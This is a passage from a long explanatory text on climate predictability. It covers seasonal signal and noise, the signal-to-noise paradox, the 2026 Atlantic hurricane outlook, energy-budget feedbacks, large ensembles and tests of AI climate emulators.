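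σ √[(2/n) × (1 + φ)/(1 − φ)].

The table shows how many years each simulation needs for this standard error to fall to a tenth of σ.

| Correlation φ between years | Share of next year's variance that is predictable | Simulated years needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 200 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 600 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 3,800 |

So Lorenz's conclusion holds if the two climates being compared have the same year-to-year variance and the changed condition shifts them by the same amount. But a system with a long memory may also respond more strongly. If the changed condition adds a constant push F every year, the average shifts by F/(1 − φ), because part of each push carries over into later years. When the simulation is much longer than the system's memory, the standard error also grows by a factor of 1/(1 − φ). The ratio of the shift to its standard error is then F√n/(s√2), where s is the standard deviation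 of ε. This ratio does not depend on φ, so the more predictable system is no harder to study.

The trade-off is therefore not a general law, and where it holds, it increases the computation needed without limiting what researchers can learn. Lorenz suggested reducing the computation by holding the sea surface temperature fixed in the model, though this fails if carbon dioxide acts by warming the sea. The large models of his time ran at most about 100 times faster than real time, so simulating 3,800 years would have taken 38 years.

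Martin, Brenowitz and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Range Distillation*, used an AI model of the atmosphere and sea surface to simulate 18,000 years in four hours on 96 graphics processors. About 14% of the runs became unstable, leaving some 15,000 usable years. They then trained a second AI model on these simulated years to forecast weekly averages several weeks ahead. After adjustment to real data, the second model's skill was comparable to that of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, and training on simulated years worked better than training only on the 40-year record. However, the simulating model has only nine variables and was trained on data from the recent past, so it is better suited to showing what weather goes with today's sea-surface patterns than to predicting the effects of doubled carbon dioxide.

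### Signal and noise in a season

Seasonal forecasters call the part of a season set by slow components the *signal* and the rest *noise*. In the notation of Roberts (2026), in *Estimating ensemble-mean anomaly correlations and the ratio of predictable components*, the forecast for season j by ensemble member k is

zₖⱼ = sⱼ + nₖⱼ.

All members share the signal s, and each has its own noise n. Averaging many members removes the noise and leaves the signal. If the signal accounts for a share p of the variance of real seasons, a perfect forecast of the signal has a correlation of √p with the observed outcomes.

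Averaging over time raises p, but by less when cold days tend to follow cold days. The table uses the same variances of 1 and 9, and a correlation of 0.8 between the noise on successive days.

| Averaging period | Variance of the averaged noise | Share due to the signal | Best possible correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 9 | 10% | 0.32 |
| 30 days | 2.3 | 30% | 0.55 |
| 90 days | 0.86 | 54% | 0.73 |

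If days were uncorrelated, the share for a season would be 91%. But weather persists for several days, so a season is equivalent to only about ten independent days. Forecasters also can't average over indefinitely long periods, because the slow part eventually changes too.

The most useful slow component is *El Niño*, a warming of the central and eastern tropical Pacific that returns every few years and often lasts most of a year. It shifts tropical thunderstorms eastwards, and the heat they release changes winds far from the Pacific. Its cold counterpart is La Niña. Forecasters can often follow either one for months, but they have difficulty in spring, before it is clear whether the Pacific will warm or cool. According to *NOAA's hurricane outlook misses one way* (Olson, 2026), forecasts made in April explain less than a third of the variation in the El Niño–La Niña cycle.

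### Models that predict reality better than themselves

In 2014, the UK Met Office reported skilful forecasts, months ahead, of the winter North Atlantic Oscillation, the pressure pattern that affects European winters. The ensemble mean had a correlation of about 0.6 with the observed oscillation (University of Reading, *The North Atlantic Oscillation and the Signal to Noise Paradox*), but its average correlation with the model's own ensemble members was only 0.18 (Strommen and Palmer, 2019, *Signal and noise in regime systems*). It therefore explained about 36% of the variance in the observed oscillation but only 3% of the variance in the model's members.

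This is the *signal-to-noise paradox*, which Adam Scaife and Doug Smith of the Met Office reviewed in 2018. In a reliable ensemble, reality behaves like one more member, so the two correlations should be equal apart from sampling error. Their ratio, called the *ratio of predictable components*, is about 3 here.

A model can have the right signal at the wrong strength. Suppose each real winter is 0.6S + 0.8W, where S is the signal, W is noise and both have variance 1. Each ensemble member is 0.2S + 0.98W′, with its own noise W′. Real winters and ensemble members then have the same total variance. With very many members, the ensemble mean is 0.2S, which has a correlation of 0.6 with reality and 0.2 with any one member. Correlation doesn't depend on the strength of the predicted signal, so the forecast looks good even though the departures from normal it predicts are much too small.

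Such a model needs a large ensemble. Roberts gives a formula for the loss of correlation with N members, when p is the signal's share of the model's variance:

r = r∞ √[Np / (1 + (N − 1)p)].

| Ensemble members | Correlation with reality, weak signal (p = 0.04) | Correlation with reality, realistic signal (p = 0.36) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| 50 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| 200 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

Forecasters can compensate by scaling up the ensemble mean, here by a factor of three. Researchers often estimate the limit of predictability by testing how well a model predicts its own members, but if the model's signal is too weak, the real world may be more predictable than that estimate suggests. Smith (2020) also warned that regional climate projections might contain too much internal variability and too weak a response to forcing.

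*The Signal-to-Noise Paradox in Climate Forecasts* (Weisheimer, Baker and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop that discussed possible causes of the paradox. Most of them would weaken the signal on its way from the tropics to the North Atlantic. Models underestimate how strongly tropical conditions affect distant regions, even when given observed sea-surface temperatures. Almost all models also underestimate a feedback in which passing storms help keep the jet stream in a shifted position. Poor simulation of the exchange between the Atlantic and the air above it may contribute, and coarse grids may cause several of these faults.

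Strommen and Palmer base their explanation on *regimes*, a few preferred patterns that the winter circulation moves between. If a model leaves these patterns too easily, each ensemble member wanders more than the real atmosphere does, and the noise is too large. *A hypothesis on ergodicity and the signal-to-noise paradox* (2023) also starts from multiple regimes, but argues that they can make ensemble averages differ from time averages.

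The paradox might also have arisen partly by chance, from the years studied. With 20 winters, a measured correlation of 0.6 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8. Siegert and colleagues (2015), in *A Bayesian framework for verification and recalibration of ensemble forecasts*, allowed for this uncertainty and still found it very probable that the Met Office model's signal was too weak. But Weisheimer and colleagues describe forecasts of past winters covering 110 years, and the paradox was absent from those for the middle of the twentieth century. A few extreme winters also contributed most of the effect. Roberts and Vitart (2024), in *Ensemble reliability and the signal-to-noise paradox in large-ensemble subseasonal forecasts*, point out that a perfectly reliable ensemble shows no paradox if the sample is large enough. This does not rule out a short record producing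 one by chance.

There is good evidence that some forecasts of recent decades had too weak a signal over the North Atlantic, but the evidence that this fault is constant in size is much weaker. Participants in the workshop agreed that the problem remained unsolved and probably had several causes.

### The 2026 Atlantic hurricane season

Hurricane outlooks apply the same reasoning to counts of storms. On 21 May, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA, 2026) forecast a 55% chance of a below-normal Atlantic season, 35% of a near-normal one and 10% of an above-normal one. It also gave three ranges for storm counts, each with 70% confidence.

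| | May forecast | Average season | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named storms | 8–14 | 14 | 10 |
| Hurricanes | 3–6 | 7 | 1 |
| Major hurricanes | 1–3 | 3 | 1 |

The main reason for the low forecast was El Niño. Over the tropical Atlantic, it increases *vertical wind shear*, the change in wind speed and direction with height, which can tear a storm apart before it becomes a hurricane (Eos' *NOAA forecasts a below average hurricane season* (2026)). The El Niño became one of the strongest on record. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) attributes the accurate seasonal forecast to the early prediction of El Niño. The forecast was accurate about the general level of activity, but the number of hurricanes fell below the predicted range.

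Even if forecasters knew the season's conditions perfectly, they could not predict the exact number of hurricanes, because many combinations of storms can occur under the same general conditions (NOAA, 2025). If the conditions of 2026 set an average of 4.5 hurricanes, the middle of the forecast range, and hurricanes form independently of one another, the count follows a Poisson distribution, with a 66% chance of 3 to 6 hurricanes and a 6% chance of one or none. Forecasters would therefore need a range about as wide as the one they gave even if they knew the average exactly.

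The season's only hurricane, Isaias, made landfall near Destin, Florida, on the evening of 9 October with winds of 105 miles per hour (National Hurricane Center, *Hurricane Isaias Tropical Cyclone Update*, 2026). The outlook, issued 141 days earlier, contained no information about that date or place. Nine days before landfall, the hurricane specialist Lowry (2026) wrote in *Mostly Quiet Start to October for the Atlantic* only that something might develop over the southern Gulf of Mexico late the following week. Five days before landfall, the chances of development were still low (Preite, *Tropics Check*, 2026).

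Early on 5 October, four days before landfall, the National Hurricane Center gave the disturbance a 50% chance of developing within a week (Salinas (2026), in *National Hurricane Center Monitors Disturbance in Gulf*). By late afternoon, the chance was 80% (The Eyewall (2026), in *It only takes one*). Between those two forecasts, Truchelut (2026), in *The System is Down*, told people from Louisiana to the Florida Panhandle to watch for its approach from Friday to Sunday. The disturbance became Isaias, which arrived on the Friday, towards the eastern end of that coast.

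Three days before Hurricane Isaias made landfall, Google DeepMind's hurricane model predicted the time to within a few hours and came closest to the right location, according to preliminary results in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026). The European and American physics-based ensembles put landfall too far west and at least 24 hours too late. Forecasters could not be certain in advance which model was right, although DeepMind's had performed well the previous season. On 8 October, the day before landfall, the threatened coast still stretched from Mississippi to the Florida Panhandle (CBS News, *Isaias becomes first hurricane of 2026 Atlantic season, threatens northern Gulf Coast*, 2026).

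### What one season shows

A single below-normal season is weak evidence for an outlook that gave it a 55% chance. A forecast made with no information might have given each of the three categories a one-in-three chance. Someone who initially trusted the two forecasts equally should now assign a 62% probability to NOAA's, because 0.55/(0.55 + 0.33) is 0.62.

The count of hurricanes is stronger evidence, even though it fell outside NOAA's range. Under the Poisson assumption, the probability of exactly one hurricane is 5% if the average is 4.5, but only 0.6% if it is the usual 7. The outcome was therefore about eight times as likely under the outlook as under climatology. Real counts vary somewhat more than a Poisson distribution allows, so the true ratio is smaller.

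One quiet season also doesn't show how much El Niño contributed. An El Niño developed in 2023 too, but the Atlantic was the warmest on record. That August, NOAA (2023) raised its probability of an above-normal season from 30% to 60%, and 20 named storms formed that year.

A longer record is a better test of the forecasts, and NOAA publishes a table that compares the midpoints of its forecast ranges with the outcomes. The figures below, calculated from that table, cover 2001 to 2024. The first row shows the error from predicting 14 named storms and 7 hurricanes every year.

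| Forecast | Typical error, named storms | Typical error, hurricanes | Correlation, named storms | Correlation, hurricanes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average season | 5.6 | 3.2 | – | – |
| NOAA in May | 5.4 | 3.0 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| NOAA in August | 3.6 | 2.5 | 0.79 | 0.62 |

In May, the midpoints were barely more accurate than predicting an average season. By August, forecasters know much more about the Pacific and Atlantic, and the storms that have already formed count towards the total. Colorado State University also finds that the skill of its own outlooks increases as the peak of the season approaches.

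Olson compared NOAA's May ranges with the outcomes from 2003 to 2025, using data compiled by an AI agent. The number of named storms fell within the range in 14 of 23 seasons, or 61%. That is compatible with the stated 70%, since chance alone would often produce a gap of two seasons. The direction of the misses is harder to attribute to chance. NOAA's range was too low in eight of the nine misses, including 2005, when it predicted 12–15 storms and 28 formed, and 2020, when it predicted 13–19 and 30 formed. If misses in either direction were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur about 4% of the time.

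May forecasts of the hurricane count can improve, but there is probably a limit to how much. From 2001 to 2024, the count had an average of 7.7 and a variance of 10.3. A Poisson count has a variance equal to its average, so if hurricanes form independently, about 7.7 of the 10.3 is noise. Only the remaining quarter of the variance would be predictable from the season's conditions, which would limit the correlation between forecasts and actual counts to about 0.5. NOAA's May forecasts have achieved 0.34, although 24 seasons are too few to determine either correlation precisely.

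## How climate statistics respond to changed conditions

Seasonal forecasts start from the present state of the ocean, and most of their skill disappears within a year. Projections of global warming can extend decades ahead because they hardly depend on the present state. They are predictions of the second kind and depend on the size of the *forcing*, an outside influence that changes the climate's statistics, and on how strongly the climate responds to it.

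Conservation of energy makes the response of the global average far simpler than the weather. Winds and ocean currents move heat around the planet but can't add to its total. The Earth gains almost all its energy from sunlight and loses it by radiating to space.

### The planet's energy budget

Suppose that the global average surface temperature has risen by T since some starting point. The simplest equation for T is

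C dT/dt = F − λT.

F is the forcing in watts per square metre, the amount by which absorbed sunlight would exceed outgoing radiation if the surface had not yet warmed. C is the heat capacity of the part of the planet that warms, mostly ocean. The feedback parameter λ is the extra energy that each square metre sends to space per degree of warming. The warming T grows until λT equals F, so it eventually reaches F/λ.

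The term λT also explains why errors in the weather don't accumulate in the global average. If a run of unusual weather leaves the planet slightly too warm, the planet radiates more heat and cools again. Two simulations with different storms therefore stay close to the same global temperature.

In 2021, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, estimated the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide at 3.93 W/m² and the feedback parameter λ at 1.16 W/m² per degree. These values give an eventual warming of 3.93/1.16, or about 3.4°C.

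Most of the uncertainty comes from λ. If the planet warmed evenly and nothing else changed, λ would be about 3.2 and the warming only 1.2°C. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas. This lowers λ by 1.3, after allowing for the way temperature changes with height. Melting snow and ice lower it by about 0.35, and changes in clouds by about 0.4. The cloud effect is the least certain.

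| Feedback parameter λ | Position in the IPCC's estimate | Eventual warming |
|---|---|---|
| 1.81 | upper end of the 90% range | 2.2°C |
| 1.54 | upper end of the two-in-three range | 2.6°C |
| 1.16 | best estimate | 3.4°C |
| 0.78 | lower end of the two-in-three range | 5.0°C |
| 0.51 | lower end of the 90% range | 7.7°C |

Because λ is in the denominator, a symmetrical range for λ produces an asymmetrical range for warming. Raising λ by 0.38 reduces warming by 0.8°C, while lowering λ by the same amount adds 1.7°C. The IPCC narrowed the warming range by adding evidence from past climates and from the warming since the nineteenth century. Its overall best estimate is 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C.

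Recent warming says less about λ than one might expect. If F is switched on suddenly and stays constant, the solution of the equation is

T(t) = (F/λ)(1 − e^(−λt/C)).

In the first few years this is close to Ft/C, which does not contain λ. Suppose that only the top 100 metres of the ocean warm. Three years after a sudden doubling of carbon dioxide, a planet with λ = 1.54 has warmed by 1.0°C and one with λ = 0.78 by 1.1°C, although the second will eventually warm about twice as much.

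The deep ocean delays the warming further because it absorbs heat for centuries. During that time, the warming is roughly F/(λ + κ), where κ is the heat that passes into the deep ocean per degree of surface warming. If κ is about 1 W/m² per degree, a gradual doubling of carbon dioxide produces 1.8°C of warming by the time it is complete, and the two-in-three range for λ gives 1.5 to 2.2°C. Warming over the next few decades is therefore easier to predict than the eventual total, as long as the forcing is known.

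The value of λ depends on how clouds, humidity and ice change as the planet warms. Conservation of energy doesn't determine λ, so researchers have to work out these changes from observations and detailed models.

### How weather becomes slow climate variation

In the energy budget above, the temperature never changes unless the forcing does. Many simple climate models of the early 1970s had the same property because they included only the average effect of the weather. To explain natural fluctuations, researchers looked for outside causes, such as changes in the Sun. Hasselmann (1976), in *Stochastic climate models*, proposed that the weather itself was enough. His idea amounts to adding a random term w(t) to the budget:

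C dT/dt = F − λT + w(t).

The method relies on weather changing within days, while sea temperature, ice and vegetation take months or longer to respond. A season of weather therefore acts on the ocean as a long series of nearly independent pushes. Hasselmann compared this to Brownian motion, in which a large particle wanders because many much smaller ones keep hitting it.

Suppose that each five-day spell of weather randomly warms or cools a patch of sea by 0.1°C. These changes partly cancel, so the patch's typical departure from its normal temperature grows with the square root of the number of spells. It reaches 0.85°C after one year and 1.7°C after four. If the patch also loses one eighteenth of its departure in each spell, which gives it a memory of about three months, the typical departure levels off at about 0.3°C. The sea then has warm and cold periods lasting months, even though each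 spell of weather lasts only five days.

The strength of the fluctuations at frequency ω is proportional to

1 / (ω² + (λ/C)²),

so slow fluctuations are stronger than fast ones, as climate records show. A few weeks of weather data can be enough to estimate the random pushes, and the equation then gives the size of fluctuations over much longer periods.

Hasselmann also showed that the feedback term is necessary, because without it random weather would, within about a century, change the extent of ice cover as much as an ice age does. He concluded that researchers should look for the negative feedbacks that stabilize the climate rather than for mechanisms that amplify small disturbances.

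In the same model, predictions of the first kind have limited skill. Hasselmann's measure of skill compares the size of a predicted change with the typical error, excluding anything persistence or climatology would have predicted. If an ocean temperature starts one standard deviation from normal and a fraction a of that departure is expected to remain, the forecast scores √((1 − a)/2) against persistence and a against climatology. The lower of the two scores peaks at 0.5, when a is one half. Persistence is harder to beat while a is above one half, and climatology is once a falls below it. This limit applies to forecasts of natural fluctuations but not to the forced warming F/λ, which doesn't depend on the ocean's starting temperature.

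### Estimating the response from natural fluctuations

In Hasselmann's equation, λ determines both how quickly natural departures from the average fade and how far a forcing moves the average. In 1975, Cecil Leith suggested using the climate's natural fluctuations to estimate how it would respond to a forcing. Physicists call the general principle linking fluctuations and response the *fluctuation–dissipation theorem*.

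The simplest case is the year-to-year model used for Lorenz's two kinds of prediction, in which each year's anomaly is φ times the previous year's plus noise. Adding a constant push f each year eventually shifts the average by f/(1 − φ). Because φ is also the correlation between successive years when there is no push, a record from before the push can be used to estimate the shift. If that correlation is 0.8, a push of 0.1°C a year will eventually shift the average by 0.5°C.

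With many variables, the shift in their averages is

[∫₀^∞ G(τ) G(0)⁻¹ dτ] f,

where f lists the pushes on the variables and G(τ) is the table of covariances between their values at one time and their values a time τ later. For the energy budget, the correlation fades as e^(−λτ/C), so the integral is C/λ. The push is F/C degrees per unit of time, and their product is F/λ, the same answer as before.

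The method works only when the push is small enough that doubling it would double the response. Changing the logistic map's constant from 4 to 3.2 is too large a push, because the chaos disappears. The formula above also assumes that the fluctuations roughly follow a normal distribution. More general versions don't need this assumption, but they require detailed knowledge of the actual distribution, which is hard to obtain for a system with millions of variables.

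The record must also be long and include the slow parts of the system. With 100 years of data and a true φ of 0.8, the standard error of the estimated correlation is about 0.06. Estimates within one standard error of the true value range from 0.74 to 0.86, which gives a multiplier 1/(1 − φ) between 3.8 and 7.1. If the deep ocean takes centuries to adjust, a century of data shows little of its contribution. Natural fluctuations must also resemble the response of interest. Carbon dioxide in the real atmosphere has never varied at random while everything else stayed constant, so the record may contain little information about some effects of the gas.

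For these reasons, climate scientists mostly estimate the response by simulating it. But random weather creates "climate noise" that can hide the signal of an outside forcing, as Leith (1978) pointed out in *Predictability of climate*.

### Forty simulations of the same future

To separate the signal from the noise, climate scientists use a *large ensemble*, running one model many times with the same forcing and slightly different starting states. The differences can be as small as a rounding error. In a widely used ensemble that Jennifer Kay and colleagues described in 2015, they were about 10⁻¹⁴°C in air temperature. Within weeks, chaos makes the weather in the runs unrelated, but they all still respond to the same forcing.

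The average of the runs estimates the forced response, and their spread around that average estimates the internal variability. With 40 runs, the average is typically about 16% as far from the forced response as a single run is.

In *Communication of the role of natural variability in future North American climate*, Deser, Knutti and colleagues (2012) used 40 runs of a model from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research. All began with the same ocean, land and sea ice, but their atmospheres came from different days in December 1999 and January 2000. In every run, carbon dioxide rose from about 380 parts per million in 2000 to 570 in 2060. The table gives the lowest and highest warming from 2005 to 2060 among the runs.

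| Area | Winter | Summer |
|---|---|---|
| All land on Earth | 2.1 to 2.5°C | 1.9 to 2.3°C |
| United States without Alaska and Hawaii | 0.8 to 3.4°C | 1.3 to 3.4°C |
| Seattle | −0.1 to 4.1°C | 1.5 to 4.2°C |
| Phoenix | 0.9 to 2.7°C | 1.4 to 3.0°C |
| Mazatlán, Mexico | 1.0 to 2.5°C | 0.8 to 1.8°C |

Winter warming averaged over all land barely differs between runs, but Seattle's winters warm by 4°C in one run and cool slightly in another. The highest and lowest of 40 draws from a normal distribution are usually about 4.3 standard deviations apart, so the range across runs can be used to estimate the typical internal variation. By this estimate, the forced winter warming is about 25 times the typical internal variation for all land, but only about twice the typical internal variation for Seattle.

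Local changes in rain and snow are even less certain. Across the runs, the change in winter precipitation over the southern half of North America ranges from −23% to +17%, while precipitation over the northern part increases in every run, by 9 to 18%. Global land precipitation increases by 6 to 8%.

Averaging over a larger area does not always narrow the range of warming across runs. The range is wider for the United States than for Phoenix because slow shifts in the large-scale winds can warm or cool most of the country together. A run with extra warming in the United States tends to have less in Canada, China or parts of the tropical Pacific, so the differences cancel only in a global average.

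These ranges probably overstate the uncertainty in some places, since the model's variability in parts of North America was 15–25% too large. Even so, they show that a 55-year trend at one place is a poor test of a climate model. The real world will produce only one of the possible trends, and a model with a perfect forced response could still simulate a very different trend for Seattle.

### Where the uncertainty comes from at each lead time

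In *The potential to narrow uncertainty in regional climate predictions* (2009), the climate scientists Ed Hawkins and Rowan Sutton divided the variance of climate projections into three parts:

total = internal variability + differences between models + differences between emissions scenarios.

Internal variability stays about the same size at all lead times. Models disagree more as the forcing grows, mainly because their values of λ and rates of ocean heat uptake differ. Scenarios for future emissions start out almost identical and then separate, partly because carbon dioxide accumulates in the air.

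Hawkins and Sutton found that uncertainty in regional climate forecasts one or two decades ahead comes mainly from internal variability and differences between models. Many decades ahead, it comes mainly from differences between models and between scenarios. Internal variability matters more for smaller areas and shorter lead times.

The table illustrates this pattern with round numbers that are not Hawkins and Sutton's own. Internal variability gives decade averages a standard deviation of 0.07°C globally and 0.3°C in a region. At both scales, the standard deviation between models is 0.06°C after one decade and grows in proportion to time, while the standard deviation between scenarios is 0.01°C after one decade and grows with the square of time.

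| Lead time | Global: internal / model / scenario | Regional: internal / model / scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 57% / 42% / 1% | 96% / 4% / 0% |
| 40 years | 6% / 65% / 29% | 52% / 33% / 15% |
| 70 years | 1% / 42% / 57% | 18% / 35% / 47% |

The percentages are shares of the total variance, which grows over time. The global total is about 50 times larger after 70 years than after 10, so internal variability becomes a small share even though it does not shrink.

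Deser, Knutti and colleagues expect little reduction in the first of the three parts, because natural fluctuations are unpredictable beyond a few years or at best a decade. Better models can reduce the second, and the third depends on what people decide to emit.

The division is also hard to measure when each research group contributes only one run, because part of the apparent disagreement between models is then due to chance. Two runs of the same model can differ by 2.6°C in the winter warming they project for the United States. Larger ensembles from each model make it easier to separate chance from real differences between models.

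### How past projections turned out

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with observations. Each comparison ran from the projection's publication until 2017, or until the projection ended.

A projection can fail because it assumes the wrong emissions or because its model responds wrongly to them. Only the second is a fault in the climate physics. Hausfather and colleagues therefore used two tests. One compared the rate of warming over time. The other compared the warming per unit of forcing, which they converted to degrees per doubling of carbon dioxide:

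implied response = 3.7 W/m² × (change in temperature / change in forcing).

On the first test, 10 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. Four predicted too much warming and three too little. On the second test, 14 of the 17 were consistent. The average skill score was 0.69 on both tests, where 1 is a perfect projection and 0 is no better than predicting no change.

The best-known case is the projection that James Hansen and colleagues at NASA published in 1988. Hansen considered their middle scenario, B, the most plausible, but it gave about 54% more warming than occurred. Forcing in scenario B grew 27% faster than the best estimate of what actually happened, mainly because the scenario had too much methane and too many halocarbons, a group of industrial gases. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 shows that the projected warming per unit of forcing was about 21% too high, which is within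 the uncertainty of the observations. Roughly half of the error therefore came from the assumed emissions.

Some successful predictions were partly luck. Several models from the 1970s ignored how the ocean delays warming, so they responded too strongly to a given forcing. They also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made their forcing too weak. The two errors offset each other, so the predicted temperatures were about right and a test of temperature alone would have missed both errors.

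The comparison ends before the exceptional warmth that began in 2023. Gavin Schmidt, a co-author, wrote in *Nature* in 2024 that 2023 had been 0.2°C warmer than climate scientists expected. By a rough calculation, if every year from 2023 to 2026 were 0.2°C above the earlier trend, the trend since 1988 would rise by about 0.03°C per decade, from roughly 0.2°C. If scenario B's projected warming continued at the same rate, its overestimate would shrink from 54% to about 35%.

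A few hot years would not overturn the record of past projections, though they could matter for future ones. El Niño, which developed in both 2023 and 2026, adds temporary warmth. Cleaner air also adds warmth because it contains fewer particles that reflect sunlight. If that explains the extra heat, the error would be in the forcing that the projections assumed. If neither explains enough, the climate may be more sensitive than the central estimates suggest. Four years of temperatures alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

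### Can AI models reproduce a changed climate?

A *climate emulator* is a fast model, here a neural network, that imitates either the observed atmosphere or a slower physics-based model. Emulators are attractive for large ensembles because they need little computation. But they learn from examples, so they can reproduce a climate's present statistics without having learned what would change them.

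Many AI weather models have problems in long runs. *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* (Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them with two-year forecasts. In five, including GraphCast and AIFS, some variables eventually grew without limit. Pangu-Weather remained stable but lost its seasonal cycle. In another test, the researchers started AIFS and Aurora from the weather of 1 January but set the date to 1 June. Both moved to June conditions within days, so their seasons evidently depended more on the calendar than on the state of the atmosphere.

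A similar shortcut affects the response to carbon dioxide. ACE2, an emulator from the Allen Institute for AI, advances the atmosphere in six-hour steps and simulates about 1,500 years per day of computing. Its inputs include sea temperatures and the carbon dioxide concentration. *ACE2* (Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues, 2024) reports that the emulator closely followed global temperatures from 1940 to 2020, although it was trained to predict only two steps ahead.

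They then held carbon dioxide at its 1940 level while the seas warmed as observed. Air near the surface should still have warmed, because the ocean heats it, but ACE2 lost much of the warming trend. Sea temperature and carbon dioxide rise together in the historical record, so training on that record did not separate their effects. Watt-Meyer and colleagues did not expect ACE2 to simulate a doubling of carbon dioxide properly. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) describes this as a general limit of training on observations, since history contains only one example of the slow forced response.

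The AI Model Intercomparison Project (AIMIP) removed the shortcut by not giving the models carbon dioxide as an input. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) reports results from eight AI models that simulated the atmosphere from 1979 to 2024, using observed sea temperatures and sea ice as inputs. The developers trained the models on ERA5 data up to 2014, or mid-2016 for one model, so the last decade was mostly outside their training data. In a further test, Henn and colleagues raised all sea temperatures by 2 or 4°C. In physics-based models, the air then warms by about as much over the sea and by more over land.

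| AI models | Warming in 2015–2024 | Response to warmer seas |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM, DLESyM | captured fairly well | realistic, with extra warming over land |
| ArchesWeather, ArchesWeatherGen | captured fairly well | general warming, but no extra over land |
| ACE2.1, cBottle, MD-1.5 | too weak | too little warming over the sea, and cooling over land |

The eighth model is a second version of NeuralGCM. Most of the AI models matched the average climate of ERA5 better than a conventional physics-based model did, but they were trained on ERA5, so this is little evidence of how they respond to change. All the AI models also reproduced most of the effects of El Niño, which occurs many times in the training data. They disagreed most about conditions absent from the record.

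NeuralGCM combines a neural network with physical equations for the large-scale flow, which may explain its good result. But DLESyM is a pure neural network and also did well, so a model can respond realistically without built-in physics. The test is easier than predicting global warming because the models are given the temperature of the sea, which covers most of the planet, and don't have to predict how much it warms.

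That would require the right λ. Van Loon, Rugenstein and Barnes (2025) tested this in *Reanalysis-based Global Radiative Response to Sea Surface Temperature Patterns* by warming small patches of sea in a version of ACE2 trained on ERA5 and measuring the change in radiation at the top of the atmosphere. The response to each patch was physically sensible. But when they combined the responses to reconstruct the effect of historical warming, the expected trend in radiation did not appear. The emulator probably underestimates how much extra energy a warmer planet loses.

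AI models also differ from physics-based ones in how much they vary. *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues, 2026) found that the internal variance of monthly land temperatures was 17% lower in five AIMIP models than in five physics-based ones. In the two diffusion models, it was 68% lower. The hottest 1% of months were also more than 1°C cooler in the AI models, mostly because their seasonal cycle was too weak. Compared with ERA5, the AI ensembles varied too little, and the physics-based ensembles varied too much, by a larger margin.

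Changing how an emulator is trained can improve its response. Yermakov, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE*, hid up to 20 randomly chosen inputs at each training step so that the emulator could not rely too heavily on any one of them. This reduced the error in the 2015–2024 warming trend from −0.28 to −0.18°C per decade, which means the emulator still warmed too slowly.

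A more effective remedy is to create training examples that the historical record lacks. For *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (2026), Clark, Arcomano and colleagues ran a physics-based model nine times for five years each. The seas warmed steadily by 1°C a year, while the carbon dioxide concentration jumped to a new random value every 30 days. They then trained a version of ACE on these simulations and more ordinary ones. With seas 4°C warmer, an older version cooled the land, but the new one matched the physics-based model's temperature response to within 0.22°C. The new version also reproduced the gradual adjustment after a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide, whereas another older version jumped almost immediately to its final state.

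The emulator showed one flaw in much longer runs. Three of four 1,000-year simulations with constant conditions remained stable, but in the fourth, the simulated climate suddenly warmed by 1.6°C over about eight years, starting in year 506, after the upper atmosphere lost nearly all its water.

Ocean emulators have passed a comparable test. *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (Subel and Zanna, 2026) tested them on simulated conditions from the mid-Holocene, about 6,000 years ago, when the Earth's orbit distributed sunlight differently over the seasons. The emulators reproduced the large-scale response of the upper ocean. The total response was close to the sum of the responses to each change separately, as expected for small changes. An emulator could match the average state long before it had learned the right response, so accuracy in the training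 climate did not reliably indicate how well it would predict the response to changed conditions.

The tests by Clark and by Subel and Zanna each compare an emulator with the physics-based model it imitates. If that model has the wrong cloud feedback, a perfect emulator will have it too.

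## When climate statistics themselves are hard to predict

One of Clark and colleagues' emulator runs was steady for five centuries, then jumped to a warmer climate. Statistics from the first 500 years would have described that period accurately but given a wrong forecast for year 520. The jump was a fault in the emulator, but real systems can also shift from one set of statistics to another. Even when a system's statistics are stable, they may be hard to predict because the record is too short to show the rarest events or the model's equations are slightly wrong.

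### More than one possible climate

In *Climatic Predictability*, Lorenz classified systems by how many sets of long-run statistics they can have. A *transitive* system has only one, so every sufficiently long run gives the same climate. An *intransitive* system has two or more, and a run that settles into one keeps it forever. Ehrendorfer's equation dx/dt = x − x³ is intransitive because almost every run converges to either 1 or −1.

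An *almost-intransitive* system keeps one set of statistics for a long time and then changes to another without an outside cause. Over infinite time it has a single climate, but a finite record may show only part of that climate. Lorenz's example came from "dishpan" experiments, in which a rotating pan of water, heated at the rim and cooled in the middle, imitates the circulation of the atmosphere.

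Ehrendorfer's equation becomes almost intransitive if weather adds random pushes of strength σ. A run then stays near 1 or near −1 for an average time of roughly

(2π/√2) e^(1/(2σ²)).

With σ = 0.3, a run near 1 typically fluctuates by about 0.15 and stays there for about 1,150 time units. A record of 200 units will probably contain only positive values. A normal distribution fitted to that record would give a negative value a probability of less than one in a hundred million, yet in the long run half of all values are negative. It is also hard to estimate from the record when the run will turn negative, because reducing σ to 0.25 makes the fluctuations only about a sixth smaller but lengthens the average stay to about 13,000 units.

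Lorenz discussed a conjecture that the Earth's climate is almost intransitive, with ice ages and the warmer periods between them as its two climates. All standard weather measurements come from a single warm period, so a formula that correctly relates reflected sunlight to temperature today might fail in an ice age. Simple models can't settle whether the conjecture is true, because changing one uncertain constant can turn a transitive model into an intransitive one.

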